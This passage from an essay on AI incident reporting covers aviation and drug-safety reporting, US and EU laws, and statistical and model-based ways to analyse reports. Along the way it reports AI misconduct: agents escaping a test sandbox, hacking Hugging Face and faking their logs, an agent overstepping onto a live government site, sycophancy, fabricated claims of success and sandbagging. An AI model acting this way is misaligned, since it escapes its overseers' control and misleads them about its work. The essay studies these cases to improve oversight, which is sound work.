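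The definition is narrow and covers four kinds of incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model qualify only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, and the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, which qualifies only if it raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

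Members of the public can also report, as the law firm O'Melveny points out, but only the same critical incidents, which would not include the case of the woman with the pillbox.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours and keep essentially the same definition.

The EU's threshold is lower than California's. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Both require reports of "serious incidents", which include death or serious harm to one person's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. A recruitment system that unlawfully rejected women could therefore meet the EU's threshold even if it injured no one, but it would fall far short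 of California's.

A summer 2026 incident showed how much the American definition leaves out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking skills, escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, because they had reasoned that it might store the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack, and METR's investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A developer relying only on those logs would have had a poor account of what happened.

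At a state legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the models had escaped during a safety evaluation, which KQED says the law expressly excludes. Under the four-step rule, the same incident would get an immediate close reading. The L-1011 report would not meet a threshold like California's either, since everyone on board walked away. A threshold based on harm already done excludes the near misses that Billings hoped to learn from.

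OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state's attorney general sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). So reporting was not compulsory for an incident serious enough to lead to a lawsuit.

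OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether the company had to report at all. The European Commission's guidance lists cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. The EU also does not require an independent outside investigation, which GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) identifies as a gap. Macrae would probably consider that worse than a narrow definition, because he values reports mainly for the investigations they start.

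California can still decide much of this in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the method of triaging information about AI incidents as one of the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

### Voluntary reporting to the federal government

By late 2026, the US federal government was moving towards a broader definition of a reportable incident, though no statute supported it. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers have an obligation to disclose such incidents, but it specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*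 (Aydogan, 2026).

A week later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains their central term, a control incident, as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The agencies also want to hear about near misses. The visa applications seem to fit the definition of a control incident, and they harmed nobody.

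This definition is closer to Billings's approach than any of the state laws are, because it depends on what the system did, not on how many people it hurt. The incentives have also moved closer to his approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (2026) reports that in mid-November the task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, which is roughly equivalent to the pilots' immunity. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required a company to report an escape like the one at OpenAI.

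Companies may still hesitate to submit candid reports, which Hoefer warns could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. The recipients also include the National Security Agency, which is not the kind of neutral body Billings had in mind. The Linux Foundation's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, an industry alternative, would admit governments only as observers. Accascina objects that it has no equivalent of NASA, a public institution with no commercial stake.

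### When every report looks ordinary

The case for reading only unusual reports is weakest for reports like the student's essay report, which went on file. Suppose a chatbot praises weak work for millions of students, who then revise less and learn a little less. Each complaint would be mild and familiar, so filing it would follow the rule, and the staff might never see that the total harm was large.

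The patient-safety magazine PSQH noted in 2007 that reporting systems also help by assembling reports that would not individually alert anyone to a problem. Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens, who had analysed more than 50,000 free-text reports from primary care in England and Wales, responded to Macrae in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. They agreed that collecting more reports for the sake of it was undesirable, but thought targeted reporting could still teach a good deal. Macrae accepted in reply that such methods can yield valuable insights into the causes of common events, but complained that in many hospitals data collection still distracted people from improvement work.

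A defender of selective reading can answer that common harms should be studied with other methods, as common falls are in Macrae's scheme. If one conversation in 100 contains undeserved praise, a random sample of 100,000 transcripts should include about 1,000 examples, even if nobody has complained. Engineers may need only one well-described report to know what to look for. Staff can also ask users to watch for the problem. This would make report counts useless for measuring how common the problem is, but it would bring in more and better accounts of it, as Macrae says of aviation.

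This works once somebody has recognised the harm and described it. Until then, the defender has to rely on the random sample of one in a hundred. In the earlier example, that sample comes to nearly 1,000 filed reports a day, and if one in 50 were about undeserved praise, the staff would read about 20 of those daily. They would probably notice the pattern, but they would do so by reading many dull reports side by side, so a good part of the objection stands. OpenAI learned of the April 2025 flattery through many complaints, and a reader who saw only one of them could easily have dismissed it as a matter of taste.

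## The case for analysing many reports together

A single complaint about flattery proves little, but ten thousand in a week probably mean that something has changed. Advocates of aggregated individual reporting therefore treat repetitive reports as useful evidence, and want to decide in advance what kind of pattern should lead to action.

### What the proposal requires

Dai and colleagues' framework has three parts. People report specific experiences with a particular system. Whoever runs the scheme combines those reports over time to work out how the system behaves. Some results then trigger action, such as a return to an earlier version of the model. People other than users could also report, such as a chatbot user's relatives or patients whose doctors use software to write up their appointments.

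A developer, a customer or an outsider could run the scheme. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix the fault, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them quiet. A hospital that buys an AI product cannot repair it, but can press the vendor for a fix and warn its own staff. A regulator or charity sees little beyond the reports it receives and has to rely on publicity or the courts to get faults fixed. In 2020 and 2021, for example, the nonprofit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos and that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

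Existing AI incident databases do not meet the definition because they mostly collect news events about any AI system. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. The entry describes what the police did, and collecting more entries like it would not show how the software tends to fail.

Flaw-disclosure schemes, such as bug bounties that pay people for finding faults, accept individual reports but usually resolve each one separately. The team behind Hyperscribe, an AI agent that drafts clinical notes, did much the same. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), the team linked each of 107 comments from late 2025 to an investigation and recorded the outcome, such as a software fix or an explanation that the product was working as designed. A team can investigate 107 comments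 one by one, and it should, because one of the problems under investigation was the contamination of one patient's data with another's, which would need attention even if nobody reported it again.

Reports that an organisation handles one by one may still contain patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the banks concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints as a whole. The data could also have supported analysis across complaints, but the system was not designed for it.

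As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme like theirs in mainstream use for an AI system. The evidence for analysing many reports together comes from an episode on social media, from medicines and vaccines, and from small studies.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April 2025, is brief and attributes the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, explains what the company's checks had found.

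OpenAI adjusts a model's behaviour by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

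OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users received the new version, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the tests required for launch measured. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and A/B tests than to the testers' impressions, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered the biggest mistake of the episode.

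OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April, four days after the release began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Dai and colleagues give a longer interval between release and withdrawal, about a week.

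Users posted examples of ChatGPT's behaviour, such as agreeing that the Earth is flat. Some complained that it had become worse at quantitative tasks. Others tested what it would praise, for instance by giving it monologues by unsavoury fictional characters. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough form of aggregation, because they showed how many people recognised the problem.

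This is good evidence that users can notice a serious fault that a developer's tests have missed. It is less certain that their posts caused the withdrawal, because OpenAI was monitoring early usage and internal signals as well as user feedback that weekend, and it did not explain how much each contributed.

The thumbs-up ratings complicate the proposal, because they too were individual feedback that OpenAI had added together, and they helped cause the problem. A thumbs-up records only that an answer pleased someone at the time, whereas the written complaints described what the model had encouraged people to believe or do. A few testers' vague unease was a better guide than many ratings that measured the wrong thing. OpenAI later promised to let such concerns block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add a trial phase for volunteers in some cases.

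The fault was also well suited to social media because it seemed to affect everyone, anybody could produce an example, and many of the examples were funny. Dai and colleagues contrast it with Reddit threads from about the same time, which described people who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Those stories reached national magazines, but OpenAI had no quick fix like a rollback, and it did not publish its estimates of psychosis and mania among users until October. A fault that affected only speakers of a minority language might never have drawn many complaints. Formal reporting is supposed to catch that kind of fault, so an episode in which informal complaints were enough offers only limited support for it.

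### Comparing the mix of complaints

Outside social media, someone has to decide how many similar reports are enough to matter. Drug regulators have to do this without knowing how many people took each drug. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a veterinary commentary, cites 727 reports of suspected reactions to paracetamol in people in 2024, against 10 for the painkiller meloxicam. The most likely explanation is that far more people take paracetamol.

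Disproportionality analysis works without exposure data because it compares the mix of complaints about each product instead of their number. In an invented example, a developer has received 1,000 reports about a new version of its model, and 40 of them mention made-up legal citations, while 60 of the 6,000 reports about its other versions do.

| | Made-up citations | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
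| New version | 40 (*a*) | 960 (*b*) | 1,000 |
| Other versions | 60 (*c*) | 5,940 (*d*) | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

PRR = [ *a* / (*a* + *b*) ] ÷ [ *c* / (*c* + *d*) ] = 0.04 ÷ 0.01 = 4

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for when such a result deserves attention: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance. Here it is about 53, so the citations would easily pass.

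The ratio depends on how many other complaints the new version draws, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that it invents citations four times as often. If the version had originally drawn 4,000 reports, including the same 40, the share would have been 1 percent and the ratio 1. If engineers then fixed unrelated bugs and 3,000 other complaints disappeared, the ratio would rise to 4 even though the citation problem was as common as before. If an outage instead added 5,000 complaints to the version's 1,000, the ratio would fall to 0.67 and hide the problem, an effect drug-safety specialists call masking.

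Cutroneo and colleagues therefore regard the method as a first screen. People should then check whether the association is new and read the narratives for timing, medical history and other explanations. Skipping that step can cause needless alarm. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes how reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, were disproportionately common among people taking statins for cholesterol. An investigation by the US drug regulator and later studies found no increase in risk. So the statistical approach also needs the expert reading that Billings recommended, but the experts read a set of similar reports together instead of looking for a single odd one.

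An AI developer is better placed than a drug regulator because it knows how many conversations each version handled. It can calculate complaints per million conversations as well as the ratio, although both figures depend on how willing people are to complain. An outside body without access to the logs would have to rely more on the ratio.

Experience with drugs also suggests that reports suit some harms much better than others. Cutroneo and colleagues consider them most useful for rare, serious reactions that seldom have another cause. For events that are common even without the drug, such as heart attacks and cancers, they prefer healthcare databases. Undeserved praise for students' essays is more like the second group, because students do badly for many other reasons. A sample of transcripts would probably work better than reports for studying it.

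### Finding the people a system harms most

The case for analysing reports together is stronger when individuals cannot tell that they are part of a pattern. Someone who is denied a loan, for example, does not know how the bank treated similar applicants. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a system harms one group more than others. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system or was subject to it.

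If older people are 10 percent of a chatbot's users but send 17.5 percent of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Either the chatbot harms them more often or they are readier to report. The two explanations multiply:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per real harm, again divided by the average. Reports alone cannot separate the two, so the test needs an assumption about the second. If the over-representation is at least *β*, and no group's relative reporting exceeds *b*, then

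relative risk ≥ *β* / *b*

Dai, Gradu and colleagues give the example of *b* = 1.25, meaning that no group over-reports by more than 25 percent. An over-representation of 1.75 would then imply a relative risk of at least 1.4, so the group suffers harm at least 40 percent more often than average. But this conclusion depends on the assumed value of *b*, which cannot be confirmed from the reports. If older users are in fact twice as ready to report, the relative risk is 1.75 / 2, or about 0.88, and the chatbot harms them less often than average.

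Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator who checks for a pattern after every report will eventually find one by luck. One version of the test deals with this by treating the reports as a series of bets. Each group starts with a stake of 1, and the bet is that the group's share of reports is above a limit, say 20 percent. Each report from the group might multiply the stake by 1.4, and each report from anyone else by 0.9. If the true share is exactly 20 percent, the stake does not grow on average, since 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If the true share is 40 percent, the stake typically grows 290-fold after about 80 reports.

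The threshold of 290 would apply to a test of 29 groups with a 10 percent chance of any false alarm (29 / 0.1). The actual method adjusts the size of its bets as evidence comes in. The guarantee covers only false alarms about which groups are over-represented among the reports, and a group can be over-represented without suffering more harm.

To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated complaints using real US mortgage decisions from 2019, in which journalists had already found racial disparities. They divided about 183,000 applicants rejected by three large lenders into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a rejection as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. In the favourable simulation, 90 percent of harmed applicants complained, compared with 10 percent of those in the worst financial position. The adverse simulation reversed these rates, so most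 complaints came from people the lenders had more reason to reject.

The table shows the average number of reports before the betting version flagged its first group, and how much more often than average that group had actually suffered the harm.

| Over-representation required | Favourable: reports needed | Favourable: true relative risk | Adverse: reports needed | Adverse: true relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
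| 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 | 403 | 1.65 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1.77 | 718 | 1.68 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 1.82 | 1,688 | 1.71 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test did better than its assumptions would suggest. In the adverse simulation, one group's relative reporting was 2.7, far above what the thresholds allowed for, but the betting version still tended to flag groups that the lenders had treated worse. A faster version was less reliable. At a threshold of 1.6 under adverse reporting, it flagged a group after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

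Real reports may well be less reliable than the simulated ones. In the simulation, complaints depended only on a person's finances, which left out groups that distrust the reporting scheme or have never heard of it. The test also requires the administrator to know each group's share of users, and a chatbot company may not know its users' race or health.

### From six patients to a warning

In one vaccine safety case, a few individual accounts and a later analysis of many reports each supplied something the other lacked. US regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. *Myocardial infarction or myocarditis?* soon described six patients in Israel who had developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after receiving the Pfizer vaccine. All six were men, and their median age was 23. If both sexes were equally at risk, six men out of six would occur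 by chance about once in 64 times, so the series already hinted that men were at higher risk.

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) takes voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. By 11 June 2021 it had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis, from about 296 million doses. That is roughly four per million, which looks reassuring until someone divides the cases by age and sex. *SARS-CoV-2 Related Myocarditis* gives these estimated rates per million second doses, which include inflammation of the sac around the heart:

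| Age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | about 40 | 4.2 |
| 30 and over | 2.4 | 1.0 |

On 23 June 2021 a US advisory committee concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks for adolescents and young adults, and regulators added the risk to the vaccines' fact sheets, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2020-2021*. *COVID-19 Vaccination and the Rate of Immune and Autoimmune Adverse Events* cites an estimate that a million vaccinations of males aged 12 to 29, the group at greatest risk, could prevent 560 hospital admissions and six deaths. The committee needed the breakdown to weigh the risk and the benefit for the same people.

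Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran their test on the VAERS reports in order of arrival, looking for groups with at least twice their expected share of reports. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. *Disentangling a Thorny Issue* notes that European regulators began their own review in April. The American committee's decision came three months after the hypothetical alarm. An alarm only starts an investigation, so the test would not have saved all that time, but it might have directed attention to young men sooner.

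However, the test could not have discovered myocarditis, because the researchers selected reports that mentioned the condition. They acknowledge that an administrator in early 2021 would have needed a reason to do so, such as the doctors' case reports. In this case, unusual reports of the kind Billings prized pointed to myocarditis, and analysing many reports together could then show who was most at risk.

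Conditions will seldom be this favourable for AI systems. Myocarditis is a recognised diagnosis, it usually appeared within days of an injection, and the government had figures on how many people of each age and sex had received the vaccine. A person who gradually comes to rely on bad advice from a chatbot has no diagnosis and no obvious date to report.

### What doctors' comments on an AI scribe revealed

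An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that doctors in a large US hospital system typed into one such product between June 2024 and October 2025. The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors. Only 467 appointments, or 0.93 percent, had a written comment.

The researchers used software to group similar comments. It first classed 148 of them as noise, although many plainly concerned safety. The researchers then removed 77 comments about other matters and ran the software again on the remaining 390, which gave clearer groups. The largest, with 72 comments, concerned medication, including misspelt drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for reducing a dose gradually. Other doctors complained that the scribe had invented diagnoses or attributed one person's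 words to another. A hospital could act on these comments without knowing the exact error rate, for example by telling doctors to check every drug and dose before signing.

The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. It seems to reflect one sleep specialist who commented often, rather than a problem with how the scribe handles sleep disorders. Across the study, 415 of the 470 doctors wrote no comments, and one doctor wrote 151, almost a third of the total. The researchers tried a simple method of limiting the influence of such heavy reporters, but it did not work well.

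A lack of comments also didn't mean that doctors were satisfied, since a busy doctor may correct a mistake without reporting it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to search for errors in notes from three other scribes and found that 15.4 percent of the notes left something out. The products and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but doctors who comment on fewer than 1 percent of appointments are probably leaving most mistakes unreported. Dai, Huang and colleagues present their results as signals that safety problems exist and make no claim about how common they are.

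### Uneven reporting, publicity and campaigns

The sleep specialist was presumably trying to help, but still distorted the results. Differences between groups of people could distort them more, because they look exactly like differences in harm. Hammad and colleagues, who work for the drug company Takeda, warn that a gap between men and women in drug reports may only reflect who visits doctors or which drugs they receive. They would allow subgroup analysis for exploration but call its findings speculative until other studies confirm them. A drug company has an obvious interest in fewer published alarms, but the warning is sound, because a modest change in how readily the older chatbot users reported problems reversed the conclusion.

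Dai and colleagues accept that reports are one-sided and may be too biased or noisy to use. They suggest assuming a limit on how far reporting rates vary, or gathering outside information, such as by verifying some reports. Verification is much better, and a developer that holds the transcripts can do it with little effort. The developer could also randomly sample conversations from the group that the test flagged and measure the rate of harm directly. The bias in the reports would then matter much less, because the developer would be using them to decide where to look.

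Once a newspaper or regulator links a drug to a side effect, doctors and patients report that combination more often. Lawsuits can also increase reports. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend tracking the ratio over time and comparing reports from before and after the publicity. They add that recent studies have found the effect less important than people once feared. It could be stronger for AI products, whose users can read about a fault and report it on the same screen within minutes. For example, a rise in complaints about flattery after OpenAI's two posts about sycophancy would have been very hard to interpret.

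An organised campaign needs few people to create a false signal. In the example of the made-up citations, suppose that only 10 of 970 genuine reports about the new version mentioned the problem, which is close to the 1 percent for other versions. Thirty people who agreed to file the same complaint would bring the figures to 40 in 1,000 and the ratio to 4. The betting test in its basic form offers no protection, because it assumes that reports arrive independently.

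Dai and colleagues compare this risk to review bombing, in which crowds flood a website with hostile ratings. They reply that a scheme's design and incentives can encourage honest reports, and that only experience with a real scheme will show how people behave. That is a fair reason to run a trial, but it does not yet answer the objection. Requiring a transcript with each report would help, since the developer could confirm that the conversation took place. An outside body would find that harder to confirm, and campaigners could still provoke the failure on purpose.

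Proposals also differ on how much to collect. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a government-linked system for AI that would begin with compulsory reports of narrowly defined, severe events. They fear that broad criteria would overwhelm an agency with low-priority reports. Analysing reports together depends on those mild reports, because patterns appear only when there are many of them. The two approaches are partly compatible, since Gailmard and colleagues would also accept voluntary reports of lesser harms.

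Dai and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on the quality of the data. They compare AI systems to governments, which need the continuing consent of the people they govern, and conclude that the public should be able to object to a system after its release. Clustering people's conversations, as Clio does, may reveal their problems but gives them no way to object. The argument is persuasive but limited, because people gain little from a right to object if the developer can ignore their objections, as it can when it runs the reporting scheme itself.

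Before anyone can calculate a ratio or run a test, a person or a program has to recognise that "it invented a court case" and "the ruling it gave me doesn't exist" describe the same fault. The researchers in the scribe study could check their groups by hand because they had only 467 comments.

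## The case for having language models read and write the reports

Language models are good at recognising when two differently worded complaints describe the same fault, and they can compare every report with every other. On this view, the size of the expert staff no longer limits a reporting scheme. At Clio's prices, a first reading of a day's 100,000 reports would cost about $50, and would otherwise need about 2,080 people. Some would also have models write reports, because a model takes part in every interaction, including those where the user notices nothing wrong.

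### From free text to an expert's desk

A language model would first extract the facts from each account. From the report about the pillbox, it would record the product, the request (copy a medication chart), the error (a weekly drug scheduled daily) and the outcome (two extra doses, then recovery). It would leave blank anything the woman did not mention. It would then assign codes from a fixed list of problems and severities, as ASRS analysts do by hand.

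Mengesha and colleagues built a version of these two steps for their search of the AI Incident Database. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, classifies whether each entry concerns the right kind of person and the right kind of harm. It outputs true, false or indeterminate with a short reason, and estimates the lowest and highest number of instances. The researchers instructed it to choose "indeterminate" over "false" when in doubt, which keeps borderline entries from being ruled out but gives people more entries to check.

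Next, the software merges reports of the same event, such as a second report of the extra doses from the pharmacist. Missed duplicates can greatly inflate a count. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news coverage within a rolling four-day window, so a story that resurfaces a month later may be counted as a second incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm in 2025, a language model found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three cases remained.

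Grouping then brings together separate events with the same fault, such as another family's miscopied chart. The software in the AI-scribe study failed at this step, dismissing many safety comments as noise.

Finally, the system ranks the groups, perhaps by novelty, severity, possible spread and whether the cause is unknown, and passes the top ones to an expert. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitors already create considerable work for the people who check their alerts, so the ranking has to be strict. The expert also needs the original text, because a model might have summarised the L-1011 report as "roll control difficulty, landed safely" and left out the missing spoiler sensors.

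### How closely models agree with human readers

Researchers often measure agreement between two readers with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each mark 10 percent of reports as serious. If they chose at random, they would agree on 82 percent of the reports, mostly ones that neither had marked. If they actually agree on 91 percent, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

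*Accuracy is Not Agreement* (2025) tested four general-purpose language models on 50 narratives of road crashes that human experts had also assessed. Claude Opus reached a kappa of 0.81 with the experts and GPT-4 reached 0.78. All four agreed with the experts more closely than specialised crash-classification models did. However, two of the specialised models were slightly more accurate, at about 83 percent, when the researchers scored all the models against labels from the structured fields of the crash records.

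So a model's score depends partly on whether the tester trusts the form or the experts. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) similarly argues that when a model's coding of a fatal crash differs from the official coding, the model is not necessarily wrong.

For AI incidents, Mengesha and colleagues compared their model with three people on injuries and damage involving self-driving vehicles, and with four people on chatbots and self-harm. The table gives the average kappas.

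| Decision | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving: right subject | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Self-driving: right harm | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Self-driving: both | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Chatbots: right subject | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots: right harm | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Chatbots: both | 0.81 | 0.68 |

On the combined decision, the model's agreement with people fell within the range of agreement between people. The researchers call this a sanity check, because three to six pairs of people per topic are far too few to show that the model is equivalent to a person. One person agreed perfectly with the model on chatbots, which made the researchers suspect that this person had seen the model's labels. They also ran only one model, once, so the codes might change on a second run.

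These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. A good model can probably already sort ordinary reports about as consistently as people do. But the tests provide almost no evidence of how well models handle rare reports. If one report in 278 deserves an alert, as at ASRS, a sample of 50 has about a one-in-six chance of containing any, and experts would have to read more than 8,000 to find 30. NASA could run a test with far fewer reports by mixing those behind its past alerts with ordinary ones and counting how many of the alert reports a model picks out, although the model may have seen some of them in training.

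### Models that report their own mistakes

In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* described a way of training models to admit when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to report on that answer. The model lists the explicit and implied instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

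During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model turns itself in. NASA's reporting program gives pilots a similar incentive to report their own mistakes.

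OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the counts were right, then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Averaged across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9 percent if the model misbehaved half the time and 44 percent if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. OpenAI gives no rate for false admissions in the announcement's text, but describes errors in confessions as typically benign and due to honest confusion.

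OpenAI tested whether a model would also learn to deceive the judge of its confessions, using a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge in the main task, but its confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty was easier to get rewarded for. Suppose a false denial would fool the judge half the time. If the model can point to the sentence with the wrong count, an honest admission will convince the judge more often than that and so earn more reward.

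Their follow-up used a newer training run. Before training, the model often wrote that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. Afterwards, it more often named the instruction it had broken. Results seemed to get worse on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. It admitted submitting wrong answers but, in most of the missed cases, did not explicitly admit doing so to stay under the limit.

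*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a successor that puts the honest reporter in a separate set of add-on weights. These weights are off while the main model works, so training them cannot change how the main model behaves.

Instructions alone can also improve a model's reports. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. Each model answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people labelled all 3,600 responses.

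| Instructions | Falsely claimed success | Invented details | Gave a useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose what failed | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in a four-part form | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The form has fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. Without the form, the models misreported mostly under pressure. In the first three models tested, false claims of success reached 85 percent when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and were close to zero when the request was neutral. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also concludes that agents report a failure honestly when they are told about it, and that most fabrication happens when they have to infer the failure.

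Every task in Zhu and colleagues' study involved a real failure, so it did not test whether the form would also lead models to report failures that never happened.

### Can a model explain itself as a pilot can?

A pilot's report is valuable largely because it explains the pilot's decisions, such as why the Monterey pilot turned back towards the shore. NASA does not verify these explanations, and a pilot may misremember or make excuses, but the pilot made the decision and usually remembers making it.

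Some evidence suggests that models have comparable access to what they did. Barak and colleagues note that the confessing model has the same weights as the one that answered and can draw on the internal computations behind the answer, including any it never put into words. They have not yet measured how much this helps. *Split Personality Training* cites research that found causal links between models' self-reports and their internal states.

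Other experiments suggest that asking a model about a fault can itself produce a confession. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports tests in which ordinary models answered questions about traits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations. On four such traits, with 40 questions each, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed 17.5 to 20 percent of the time. Two newer Qwen models did so 0 to 2.5 percent of the time, so the problem may be shrinking, though three models are weak evidence for a trend.

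In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate others that had a hidden quirk, then asked the imitators about it. A control model trained to imitate a harmless model also generated a confession to goals of maximising engagement and collecting data. The confession was specific and alarming, but it matched no implanted quirk, and its details came largely from the wording of the question. An investigator with only that confession would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

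A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that if a model reports that everything is fine, checking the report is as hard as checking the original answer. The commenter expects confessions to expose flagrant cheating by early systems but to help much less with superintelligent ones. The objection seems right, because the argument that honesty is easier applies to admissions that come with evidence.

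A model also cannot confess a mistake it has not recognised. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for instance over ambiguous instructions. The chatbot that turned a weekly dose into a daily one would presumably have reported that it had copied the chart correctly. The fixed format further limits what a model confesses. Barak and colleagues expect a model to answer the questions on the form honestly but to leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about, which are the ones Billings most wanted reported.

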